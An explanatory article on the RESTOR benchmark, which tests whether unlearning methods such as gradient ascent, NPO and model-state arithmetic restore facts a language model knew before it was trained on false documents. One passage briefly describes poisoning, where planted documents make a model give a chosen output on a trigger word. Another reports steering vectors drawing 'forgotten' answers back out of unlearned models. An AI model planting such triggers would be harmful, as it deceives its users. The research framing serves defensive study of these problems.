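# The RESTOR benchmark: does machine unlearning restore a model's original knowledge?

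## What it means for unlearning to restore knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training documents. A language model trained on large parts of the web learns private details, copyrighted text and falsehoods, and these problems often become apparent only after training. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) built the *RESTOR* benchmark to test the unlearning of falsehoods. They teach a language model wrong facts about real people, apply an unlearning method to the documents that contained those facts, and check whether the model gives the right answers again.

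For example, a model might learn in ordinary training that Nelson Mandela was born in Mvezo, a village in South Africa. Its developer then trains it on another batch of documents, some of which place his birth in the United States, and the model starts answering "the United States". The developer finds the bad batch and runs an unlearning method on it. The model may then answer Mvezo again, which Rezaei and colleagues call recovery. It may give a different wrong answer, such as Johannesburg, which they call forgetting. Or it may still answer "the United States", which they call unchanged.

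Only recovery gives the answer the model would have given without the false documents, since a model that had never seen them would have answered Mvezo. Answering Johannesburg is in some ways the more awkward failure. That answer comes from neither the original training nor the false documents, so the unlearning has introduced a new error. A checker who looked only for the false claim would miss this error and count the unlearning as a success.

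### Retraining as the standard

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the usual formal account. Let D be the whole training set. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set R is everything else in D. If A stands for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method, the aim is

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(R).

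In words, the unlearned model should behave like a model that someone trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Retraining without F is the standard because it requires no list of what the documents taught. A model never trained on F can carry no trace of it, including side effects nobody thought to test for. But training a large language model takes an enormous amount of computation, and a developer who retrained after every complaint would be retraining constantly. Outside auditors usually cannot retrain the model at all, because they have no access to the training data. One family of methods reduces the computation by splitting the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so that retraining can start from a copy that was not trained on the bad data. Qiu and colleagues point out that this does not help with a model that has already been trained without such precautions.

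Because the retrained model is out of reach, Qiu and colleagues ask only that an unlearned language model no longer hold the content of the forget set and that it preserve all other content. The Mandela case shows that this goal is weaker than the original one. A model that now answers Johannesburg has lost the false claim and preserved whatever else it could do when unlearning began. It could not answer Mvezo at that point, so it can meet the weaker goal and still miss the original one.

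Rezaei and colleagues make the stricter standard practical again by controlling the order of training. They start with a clean model, which has not seen the false documents and which they treat as the ideal. Further training on the false documents turns it into the corrupted model, and an unlearning method turns the corrupted model into the unlearned model. Because the false documents come last, the clean model already shows what the model would have been like without them, so nobody has to retrain one for comparison. Researchers can ask the clean and unlearned models the same questions. Rezaei and colleagues call the goal restorative unlearning, meaning unlearning that removes what the documents taught and also brings back what the model knew before them.

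This set-up simplifies real training, where bad documents may be scattered among billions of good ones and there may be no saved model from before it was trained on them. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out contamination from several sources and the effects of long training. They describe success on their test as probably necessary for success in harder cases, but not a guarantee of it.

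The definition also compares the unlearned model with the clean model, not with the truth. If the clean model could not correctly answer how a minor painter died, there is nothing to restore on that question. The three outcomes above therefore apply only to facts that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.

### Removing an influence and suppressing a topic

A developer can also remove a false answer by training the model to avoid the subject. One of the baselines in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". Applied to Mandela, this method would stop the model from giving the United States as his birthplace, but the model would then give no birthplace at all, whereas the clean model gave one.

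Suppression may also leave the unwanted material in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with steering vectors, which are fixed shifts added to a model's internal activations while it answers. The researchers computed the vectors from auxiliary questions, not from the forget set, and used them to recover supposedly forgotten answers from unlearned models. They concluded that unlearning may be closer to suppression than to removal. If so, the documents still influence the weights, and unlearning has changed only how that influence shows in the model's answers.

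Restored knowledge is hard to distinguish from suppressed answers when the unlearned material concerns an obscure private person. If a single web page was the model's only source on her, neither a model trained without that page nor one that has learned to avoid her name would give any information about her. False documents about people the model already knew make it possible to distinguish the two, because a model that never saw those documents would give definite answers. Most unlearning benchmarks do not contain such cases.

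### What other benchmarks score

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and trained models on them. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, adjusted for length. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a reference model trained only on the authors to be kept, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models, which counts as good forgetting.

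TOFU thus uses the proper standard, comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. But it gives unlearning no knowledge to recover, because the reference model knew nothing about the invented authors. Ignorance is therefore the right result, and a method that could never restore a lost fact is at no disadvantage.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of true knowledge about 200 of the most famous real people. Its 13,131 probes use only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer, and they include nine kinds of adversarial prompt designed to elicit knowledge that a model appears to have lost but still retains. This makes RWKU a demanding test of removal. However, the probes are scored by overlap with the correct answer, and lower is better, so a correct answer about a target person counts against the method, whereas RESTOR aims to recover correct answers.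 RWKU also checks general abilities and uses another 11,379 probes to test knowledge of related people and subjects. A model can therefore score very well by answering incorrectly about all 200 people, as long as it performs well on everything else.

A good score on WMDP is also no evidence that a model has recovered its original knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first releasing it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, and the goal is to lower accuracy on them while maintaining scores on general tests. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, with 25% as the chance level because each question has four options. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning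 in LLMs* (2024), prompting alone reduced accuracy in every hazardous subject, without any change to the model. WMDP may not need to measure recovery, since nobody wants the hazardous knowledge back.

*OFFSIDE* (October 2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, is the closest to RESTOR in subject. Its misinformation consists of transfer rumours about 80 football players, spread over 640 images and their accompanying questions. It does not check whether the facts return once the rumours are gone. On the forget set, lower scores are better on all three measures: choosing the taught answer from four options, reproducing its wording, and agreeing with it as judged by GPT-4o.

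On the agreement measure, which is scored out of ten, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.67 before it was trained on the rumours and 9.86 afterwards. One unlearning method lowered the score to 0.57. That is an excellent result by the benchmark's rule, but by the standard of restorative unlearning the method overshot, because the score is well below the original 3.67.

In a later stage of *OFFSIDE*, the researchers train the unlearned model on corrected versions of the rumours and test it again, so any true answers at that point come from the new data. When they write that knowledge can be "recovered", they mean the rumours. The score rose from 0.57 back to 4.55 after the retraining, and they conclude that the methods had hidden the rumours rather than erased them. *OFFSIDE* therefore measures removal and how well it lasts.

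### Working from the false documents alone

A developer who wants the model to answer Mvezo could use model editing. The developer specifies the person, the property and the value the model should give from now on, and an algorithm makes a narrow change to the weights to produce that answer. Qiu and colleagues distinguish editing, which works towards a known target, from unlearning, which removes something without necessarily replacing it.

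RESTOR does not give the unlearning method the correct facts it is meant to restore. The method receives the false documents and a retain set of ordinary web text from C4, a public collection, to preserve the model's general command of language. Rezaei and colleagues deliberately excluded from that text any information about the people whose facts they had corrupted. A correct answer after unlearning must therefore come from something still present in the corrupted model's weights, so successful recovery also shows that training on falsehoods left some of the earlier knowledge in place. Methods differ widely in how much of it they recover.

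The case for the rule is that a developer who discovers a bad batch of documents knows which documents they are but seldom knows everything they damaged, and editing the model can repair only known errors. One can object that the rule is artificial for well-known facts, such as where Mandela was born, because anybody can look them up. For a handful of such facts, editing the model is probably the better remedy.

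Rezaei and colleagues see unlearning as a way to correct misinformation that slipped into the training data. They also see it as a way to undo poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents so that the model gives a chosen output whenever a certain subject or trigger word appears, though their own test covers only simple facts about people. A third use is handling requests to delete private or copyrighted material. Recovery matters less in these cases, because the model often had no earlier knowledge of the subject to restore, but it still matters. For example, a model that has to unlearn a politician's leaked medical file should still be able to describe the politician's public career.

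### Earlier work on undoing bad data

Cao and Yang first proposed machine unlearning in 2015, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), and privacy law supplied much of the early motivation. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, instead studied how to remove the effects of incorrect data when the developer has found only part of it. Working with image classifiers, they either stamped a small white pattern on some training images and gave them all the same false label, or swapped labels between two classes such as cats and dogs. They then measured accuracy on the affected kinds of image, so a method scored well only if it restored correct answers as well as removing the planted ones. Retraining is no longer the standard in this setting, because the bad data that nobody found stays in the retain set and corrupts the model again. With 1% of the training data altered,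 retraining did not remove the harm even when 80% of the altered images had been found. One method undid the effect of the white pattern when given only a tenth of the altered images, but it failed completely on the swapped labels. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested language models as well as image classifiers and found that existing methods did not remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a generous computing budget. RESTOR also tests whether correct answers return, but for factual knowledge in language models. It is easier in one respect, because the methods receive every false document, so a failure cannot be attributed to bad data that the developer overlooked.

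Keivan Rezaei, Khyathi Chandu, Soheil Feizi, Yejin Choi, Faeze Brahman and Abhilasha Ravichander posted the RESTOR paper in October 2024 and revised it in January and May 2025. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 as "RESTOR: Knowledge Recovery in Machine Unlearning". In June 2025, some of the same researchers used the benchmark in *Revisiting the Past* (2025) to test whether a new method could reverse the corruption in other models.

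## Applying three unlearning methods and reading the results

To repair the corrupted models, Rezaei and colleagues train them further on the false documents, this time with a loss that falls as their predictions of the text get worse. The three losses they compare are gradient ascent (GA), the KL method and negative preference optimization (NPO). A fourth method, task vectors, did not raise accuracy.

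### The three losses

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Take one token in a false document. Let p be its probability in the model now, and c its probability in the corrupted model before unlearning began. Their ratio, r = p/c, starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. Each method minimizes one of these quantities, averaged over the tokens of the forget set:

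- GA: log p
- KL method: −KL(P ‖ C)
- NPO: (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

In the KL method, P and C are the two models' full distributions over possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ C), is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In NPO, β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Every method also adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, weighted by λ.

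Rezaei and colleagues print their general formula with a minus sign in front of the forget loss. The sign is correct for their KL loss, which is a positive divergence that training should increase. But with their GA and NPO losses as written, it would train the model to predict the false documents better. This is almost certainly an error in the notation and not in the experiments, because GA and NPO both lowered the probability of the false answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization*, minimize both losses without the extra sign, as above.

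GA's loss has no lower limit. As p approaches zero, log p goes to minus infinity, so the model can always reduce its loss by making the text still less likely. When Zhang and colleagues ran GA on the invented authors of TOFU, the model's general ability quickly collapsed and its answers turned to gibberish. They designed NPO to prevent this. The gradient of GA's loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is simply the gradient of log p. The gradient of NPO's loss is the same, multiplied by a weight:

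2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, NPO's weight starts at 1, when r = 1. It falls to 0.67 once the token has half its original probability, 0.18 at a tenth and 0.02 at a hundredth. NPO therefore makes only very small updates on text that the model already considers unlikely, whereas GA's weight stays at 1 throughout. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that GA moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

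How soon NPO slows down depends on β. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89 when a token has a tenth of its original probability, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes GA. Rezaei and colleagues report λ for NPO but not β, so it is unknown how soon NPO slowed down in their experiments.

Any departure from the corrupted model's predictions lowers the KL method's loss, so a shift towards Johannesburg can lower it as much as a shift towards Mvezo. Zhang and colleagues doubted that developers should maximize this divergence. In their TOFU runs, the divergence exploded under GA but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO, which gave better results.

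Rezaei and colleagues set aside 100 facts with known correct answers and chose the settings that did best on them. They used two passes through the forget set for GA and KL and three for NPO, with λ at 4, 0.2 and 5 respectively. The model never trained on the correct answers, but they did influence the choice of settings. A developer with a bad batch of documents would need a similar list, which is easy to compile for famous people but much harder when nobody knows which subjects the documents damaged. All three methods had this help, so it does not explain the differences between them. It may have mattered most for GA, because Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in how GA's best stopping point varied from case to case.

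### What happened to the answers

In the main test, Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the language model Llama-3 8B with documents that each mix five false facts about a person with 5k true facts about other things, where k is a number they vary. They measured accuracy on about 1,000 questions about 50 people, with GPT-3.5 judging the model's answers against an answer key. At k = 4, or twenty true facts per document, corruption lowered accuracy from 65.84% to 45.72%. NPO raised it to 63.41%. Its recovered share, meaning the accuracy regained by unlearning divided by the accuracy lost to corruption, was therefore 88%. The other two methods lowered accuracy further, KL to 41.95% and GA to 35.29%, which are recovered shares of −19% and −52%. For k from 1 to 5, NPO always ended between 62.8% and 65%, GA always ended below the corrupted model, and KL never raised accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

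These totals combine the answers that unlearning restored with those it newly damaged. Rezaei and colleagues separate the two by sorting the questions that the clean model answered correctly. The first three rows below cover answers lost to corruption, and the last covers answers that survived it. All rows use k = 4.

| | NPO | KL | GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost answer recovered | 73.40% | 39.23% | 21.28% |
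| Lost answer replaced by a new error | 20.21% | 49.72% | 66.31% |
| False answer unchanged | 6.38% | 11.05% | 12.41% |
| Surviving answer destroyed | 3.65% | 26.26% | 32.12% |

GA removed the false answer in nearly nine cases out of ten, so it would score well on a test of forgetting alone. But in two thirds of cases it replaced the false answer with another wrong one. When asked what award Mandela had received, the clean model answered the Nobel Peace Prize, the corrupted model the Bharat Ratna (an Indian honour), and the model after GA the Legion of Honour. GA also destroyed about a third of the answers that the false documents had not changed. For example, the corrupted model still gave Mvezo as Mandela's birthplace, but GA changed it to Johannesburg. KL did comparable harm, so it lowered the model's overall accuracy even though it recovered two in five of the answers lost to the false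 documents.

NPO regained 88% of the lost accuracy but only 73% of the lost answers. Accuracy counts every correct answer, including answers to questions that the clean model got wrong. The two figures are consistent only if the model after NPO gained at least four percentage points on such questions. Some of that gain may be luck or lenient marking. For example, when the model gave Aaron Burr's languages as "English, French, Spanish, and Native American languages", the GPT-3.5 judge marked it correct, although the answer key listed only English. If the goal is to match the clean model, 73% is the better estimate of how much NPO restored.

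For facts that the clean model knew and the corrupted model got wrong, Rezaei and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token of three groups of answers: those the clean model gave, those the corrupted model gave, and other plausible values for the same relation (a property of a person, such as place of birth). Both GA and NPO lowered the log-probability of the corrupted model's answers to about its original level. NPO also raised that of the clean model's answers again, but GA barely did. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability GA took from the false answers had to go elsewhere, and much of it went to the other plausible values, which neither model had favoured.

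### How much depends on the documents

Most of the text in a k = 4 document is true and unrelated to the person. One sample document describes a false career for Aaron Burr between statements about the Sydney Opera House and Hadrian's Wall. All three methods also lower the probability the model assigns to this unrelated text. Rezaei and colleagues therefore repeated the unlearning with a narrower forget set, the k = 0 documents, which contain only the same false facts. These documents average 46 tokens, compared with 283 at k = 4.

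Another RESTOR experiment corrupted the model with documents that GPT-4 had written from different prompts. In one alternative the paper describes, GPT-4 first writes an unrelated passage, then inserts the false facts as brief statements between its sentences. The table gives accuracy at k = 4, with the recovered share in brackets.

| | Corrupted | GA | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 45.72% | 35.29% (−52%) | 41.95% (−19%) | 63.41% (88%) |
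| Only the false facts unlearned | 45.72% | 47.51% (9%) | 57.67% (59%) | 60.48% (73%) |
| Differently written documents | 39.79% | 53.26% (52%) | 56.98% (66%) | 62.05% (85%) |

The KL method did much better with the narrower forget set. It scored within 3.5 points of NPO at every k from 1 to 5, and within one point at k = 1. NPO did slightly worse with the narrower set than with the full documents at every k, by up to three points. Most of NPO's lead over KL in the main test therefore comes from how well it handles unrelated text. The narrower set helped GA less than the k = 4 row suggests. GA scored between 43% and 50% at every k, which beat the corrupted model only at k = 4 and k = 5, where the corruption was most severe.

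Unlearning only the false facts requires someone to find them. Rezaei and colleagues suggest splitting suspicious documents into segments and discarding the harmless segments. This seems feasible for a false biography inserted into an encyclopedia page, but it would be harder for an error that runs through a whole argument.

With the differently written documents, GA regained 13.46 points at k = 4, KL 17.19 and NPO 22.26 without a narrower forget set, even though the corruption was deeper than in the main test. Rezaei and colleagues do not explain why recovery was so much easier. If the false facts stood in short, separate sentences, the methods may have acted on them with less damage to the surrounding text. The result weakens the claim that GA and KL can only make a model forget. NPO still came first, KL second and GA third in all three rows, but the gap between NPO and GA shrank from 28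 points to 9.

### Where recovery fails

All three methods recovered more on relations that the clean model had known well. For relations it had answered correctly for only some of the people, lost answers were more likely to be replaced by new errors. This may be because the correct answer to a less well-known fact has a smaller lead in probability over the alternatives, so another wrong answer can more easily replace the false one when its probability falls.

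Unlearning failed most clearly on a different kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took 3,107 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia, and replaced common names with those of five famous people. For example, "John" and "George" became Quincy Jones, while "Madonna" and "Beyoncé" became Jacques Cousteau, so one passage says Cousteau appeared in *Dreamgirls* and *The Pink Panther*. Accuracy on facts about the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. After unlearning, it was 32.41% with GA, 31.17% with NPO and 28.39% with KL. The benchmark has only about a hundred facts about these people, so these differences amount to a few questions, and in practice no method recovered anything. The methods slightly lowered the probability of the corrupted answers without raising that of the clean ones.

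Document length cannot be the cause, since the SQuAD passages average 183 tokens and NPO worked with 283 at k = 4. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to the diversity of the passages but say the reasons remain unclear. The way the passages mislead may also matter. Most of them give Cousteau somebody else's life without stating a wrong birthplace or occupation that a method could make less likely, so the wrong answers follow indirectly.

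A further test varied how long the model trained on the k = 4 documents:

| Epochs of corruption | Corrupted | NPO | Share recovered by NPO | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.15% | 61.99% | −4% | 36.16% |
| 5 | 58.37% | 61.01% | 35% | 38.00% |
| 8 | 51.84% | 60.20% | 60% | 33.98% |
| 10 | 50.22% | 58.86% | 55% | 34.73% |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that NPO recovers effectively at every level of corruption, declining slightly as the corruption deepens. That is fair in absolute terms, but the recovered shares are much lower than in the main test. After three epochs (passes through the documents), there was little to recover, and NPO recovered none of it.

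The five-epoch row is also hard to reconcile with the main result. According to the published settings, the main experiment also used five epochs and documents with the same k, yet its corrupted model had an accuracy of 45.72%, compared with 58.37% in the five-epoch row. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. Some unreported change in the training evidently moved accuracy by more than twelve points, so gaps of two or three points between methods deserve little weight. NPO's lead over GA is far too large for this to cast doubt on it.

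The drop in accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how hard a model will be to repair. Ten epochs of corruption lowered accuracy less than the corruption in the main test did, but accuracy after unlearning with NPO was almost five points lower than in the main test.

### Why the right answers could return

Kevin Meng and colleagues argued in 2022 that parts of a language model work much like a lookup table, with a person's name as the key and a fact as the value. If training on false documents had simply overwritten the value, there would have been no original fact left for NPO to restore. Because NPO succeeded, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the lookup table does not fully describe how models store facts.

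A simpler explanation for the survival of the original facts is that both the corruption and the unlearning used LoRA, a training technique that freezes a model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices, and training changes only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A together might have 65,536 entries, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Corruption leaves every weight of the clean model intact, so setting BA to zero would restore the clean model exactly, without any unlearning method.

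Rezaei and colleagues chose this arrangement so that corruption and unlearning would change the same set of parameters, and a method would be able to reverse what the false documents had done. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the design also ensured that the facts survived, so their return is weak evidence of what happens when training changes all of a model's weights.

Other work on LoRA supports this reading. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning, which updates every weight, on programming and mathematics. LoRA learned less of the new material but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The rank of a change is roughly the number of independent directions in which it alters a matrix, and the changes made by full finetuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction. A typical LoRA correction could therefore cancel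 another LoRA correction exactly, but not a change made by full finetuning.

However, a model can still lose knowledge when its original weights are frozen. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found this in models trained with ordinary LoRA, and proposed a penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for that knowledge. The same thing happened in RESTOR, where the model lost twenty points after a small correction. Its answers got worse even for people the false documents had not mentioned. This suggests that the correction partly shifted the model's answers for whole relations, such as occupation, while leaving the underlying facts in place. If so, reversing one such shift would restore many correct answers at once.

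LoRA cannot fully explain the recovery, because GA and KL mostly failed under the same conditions, as did NPO on the SQuAD passages. The frozen weights made recovery possible, but its extent depended on the method and the documents. NPO plausibly succeeded because its shrinking gradient weight lets it cancel most of the false documents' effect and then slow down, whereas GA continues and introduces new errors. Corrupting a model by training all its weights and then applying NPO would test LoRA's role directly. *Revisiting the Past*, which does not mention LoRA in its account of training on the RESTOR documents, reports a much weaker recovery with NPO.

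## Repeating the test with other models, methods and questions

Rezaei and colleagues also ran the k = 4 test on Mistral 7B, a base model from a different developer. Corruption lowered its accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03%. The table gives accuracy after unlearning, with the recovered share in brackets.

| | GA | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents unlearned | 22.96% (−71%) | 36.04% (6%) | 42.47% (44%) |
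| Only the false facts unlearned | 28.58% (−38%) | 44.92% (58%) | 43.55% (50%) |

With the full documents, NPO came first again, but its recovered share was only half of the 88% it had reached on Llama-3 8B. With only the false facts, KL beat NPO by 1.4 points, or about 14 questions, so the two were nearly tied. KL's own gain of nearly nine points is a firmer result, and it matches what happened on Llama-3.

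Mistral was less accurate on the facts to begin with, which may be why NPO recovered less. Recovery on Llama-3 8B was also weaker for relations where the clean model had low accuracy. The settings may also have been a poor fit for Mistral, since the paper reports no separate tuning for it.

### Subtracting the documents' effect

*Revisiting the Past* introduces Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which needs a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved during training. The checkpoint must come from before the model saw the forget set. The method has four steps:

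1. Take the checkpoint, with weights θ₀.
2. Train it on the forget set, which gives weights θ₁.
3. Compute the forget vector, v = θ₁ − θ₀. This estimates what the documents do to a model's weights.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the final model's weights θ, which gives θ − αv.

For RESTOR, the researchers tried α at 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a tenth of the questions and kept the best value. MSA used no retain set, while the other methods used C4 as theirs. How much computation MSA needs depends on the size of the forget set, so it needs little even for a model with a huge training corpus.

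Task vectors use the same subtraction but start from the corrupted model. In the first version of the RESTOR paper, Rezaei and colleagues trained the corrupted model on the false documents for one more epoch, then subtracted α times the resulting change in its weights. This works only if that change points in the same direction as the original corruption. To check, they measured the squared distance between the resulting weights and the clean weights for different values of α. If the two directions had matched, some value of α would have brought the distance to zero. The distance shrank only somewhat, and accuracy stayed at about the corrupted model's level. They attribute this to overfitting, because the model had already learned the documents so thoroughly that the weight change from another epoch reflected little of the original corruption. MSA avoids this problem by measuring the documents'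 effect on a model that hasn't seen them before.

The later study tested MSA and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, and on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. Among the other methods, GradDiff is essentially the version of GA used in the first study. SatImp reweights the loss on the forget set, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on text from that set.

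| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| Corrupted model | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before corruption | 63.95% (96%) | 47.80% (84%) |
| MSA, earliest checkpoint tried | 59.40% (74%) | 45.67% (66%) |
| SatImp | 49.19% (24%) | 40.25% (22%) |
| NPO | 48.45% (20%) | 34.73% (−24%) |
| Task vector | 44.50% (1%) | 38.47% (7%) |
| RMU | 41.47% (−14%) | 36.00% (−13%) |
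| GradDiff | 26.08% (−89%) | 21.28% (−134%) |

MSA's best scores are less impressive than they look because they come from the checkpoint just before corruption, which is the clean model itself. Training that model on the forget set largely repeats the corruption. If the repeat were exact, θ₁ would equal the corrupted model's weights, and subtracting the forget vector once would return the clean model. The scores for earlier checkpoints are better evidence. The earliest OLMo checkpoint was trained on 500 billion tokens, about 3.5 trillion fewer than the clean model, and its forget vector still recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy. For Llama, the earlier checkpoint was the base model before instruction tuning, and it gave 74%.

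The researchers suggest that misinformation changes the weights in a distinctive direction, which even an early checkpoint can reveal. Old checkpoints did worse on TOFU, whose questions are about invented authors. MSA with the 500-billion-token checkpoint preserved the answers to 64% of questions about authors the model was supposed to remember, compared with 82% to 85% for later checkpoints.

MSA also has access to an earlier model, an advantage NPO lacks. To see whether other methods could use one, the researchers ran them on earlier checkpoints in a TOFU experiment and added the resulting weight changes to the final model. This usually made the methods worse. This is to be expected, because a method that makes known text less likely has little to undo in a model that never learned the text.

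### Why NPO recovered less

NPO's recovered share on a Llama model thus fell from 88% in the first study to 20% in the second. The two Llama models were within 1.5 points of each other both before and after corruption, so the size of the damage does not explain the difference. Several other things changed:

| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model | Llama-3 8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, instruct |
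| Unrelated text in documents | k = 4 | k not reported |
| Learning rate for corruption | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Weights trained | LoRA correction | not reported |
| Learning rate for NPO | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Weight on retain loss | 5 | 4 |
| Epochs of NPO | 3 | best of 1 to 5 |

The two studies also built on different software. No reported experiment changes only one of these factors at a time, so the cause of the conflict is unknown, though the results narrow it down a little.

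Instruction tuning cannot fully explain why NPO did worse, because it also did worse on OLMo, a base model. A lack of prior knowledge could explain the results for Mistral and OLMo, which originally answered about half of the questions correctly, but not for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered nearly as many correctly as Llama-3 8B.

Tuning plausibly explains part of NPO's result on OLMo. In the later study, the researchers fixed NPO's learning rate and retain weight in advance and chose only the number of epochs. They did not try the settings that had worked in the first study. On TOFU, by contrast, they compared 60 combinations for NPO on a small Llama model. However, the OLMo result is hard to explain by weak unlearning alone. A model that had barely changed would have stayed near 37.60%, but NPO's score was almost three points lower.

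The most important difference would be if the later study trained all the weights, because LoRA probably made the first study's corruption easier to reverse. *Revisiting the Past* used a learning rate more typical of full training than of LoRA, but this is only weak evidence that it trained all the weights. If it did, its results would suggest that much of NPO's original success depended on LoRA; otherwise, they must have another explanation.

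Gradient ascent failed much more consistently. When given the full documents, it left all four models far less accurate than they were after corruption, except with the first study's differently written documents.

### Going back to the clean model

In RESTOR, the model is trained on the false documents last, so a developer who has saved the clean model could restore every fact by discarding the corrupted model and going back to the clean one, with no unlearning needed. MSA requires a saved model anyway.

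*Revisiting the Past* replies that models keep acquiring knowledge and abilities after any given checkpoint, and that going back would lose them. This is a good answer for real training but not for the RESTOR experiments, where the corrupted model learned nothing after the clean checkpoint except the false documents. RESTOR can therefore measure whether a method undoes damage, but not whether it preserves useful things learned later.

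The researchers tested this on TOFU. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors and then on about 20 million tokens of C4, so that the material to be forgotten no longer came last. Their reference model had the same training without the authors to be forgotten. Going back to the original instruct model would have removed those authors, but also the authors to be kept and everything learned from C4.

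MSA with that instruct checkpoint did at least as well as the reference model on questions about the kept authors. TOFU's statistical test of whether the two models behave alike gave a p-value of 0.70, which is not a significant difference. With a checkpoint taken after training on TOFU, the p-value was about one in a billion.

A stricter measure gave a more modest result. For each question about a forgotten author, GPT-4o compared the unlearned model's answer with the true answer, some wrong answers and the reference model's answer, and chose the closest. It chose the reference model's answer on 45% of questions after unlearning with MSA, compared with 24% before unlearning. This test is demanding because the reference model's answers about authors it doesn't know are guesses, and a method has to reproduce those particular guesses.

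In another experiment, the model was trained on the TOFU authors twice, with training on C4 in between. Checkpoints from before the first round of TOFU training again worked best. This may be the main limit on MSA for falsehoods that circulate widely on the web, since a developer might have to go back to the start of training to find a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them. Nobody has reported a version of RESTOR in which the model gets useful training after the corruption.

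### Whether unlearning can match a retrained model

A theoretical result is relevant to how far success with one order of training carries over to another. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show that a method cannot be guaranteed to match a retrained model for every order if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set and ignores the order in which the model saw its data.

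Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. Two models fit the same two datasets in opposite orders, and their weights end up differing by Δ₀. Gradient ascent then unlearns the same n examples from both. If X is the matrix of those examples' inputs and η is the step size, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/n)XᵀX.

Every step multiplies part of the difference by a factor greater than one, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially and cannot both stay close to those of the same retrained model.

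The theorem does not rule out recovery on RESTOR, because it assumes one retrained target for both orders, whereas RESTOR fixes the order and supplies the matching clean model. The theorem also does not cover the methods as they were run, since GA, KL and NPO used a retain set and MSA used an earlier checkpoint. It does give a reason to doubt that a method that works when the false documents come last will work equally well when they come early.

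Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets and varied only the position of the dataset to be forgotten, a safety dataset of polite refusals. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one epoch of NPO lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 0.68 when that dataset had come last, and by 2.2 to 3.4 when it had come earlier.

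Yu and colleagues measured how quickly the unwanted text became less likely, and said they did not test which order left a model closest to the retrained one. *Revisiting the Past* goes somewhat further than the experiment when it cites this work as evidence that late documents are the hardest case, which would make RESTOR a demanding test. In the same Llama run, the model that forgot most slowly also changed least on the TOFU answers it was meant to keep, so slow forgetting may be compatible with good recovery.

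### Whether correct answers are enough

RESTOR tests each fact with a direct question. A model that answers Mvezo when asked for Mandela's birthplace might still reason badly about where he came from. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined the difference between stating a fact and using it. They tested further training on true statements, not unlearning, and did not use RESTOR, so their results may also apply to restored knowledge but do not measure it.

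In one test, language models trained on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, play a guessing game that no training document mentions. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits its answers. A single wrong answer does not change which city is picked. Because the rule is fixed, any change in the city picked must come from the model's answers.

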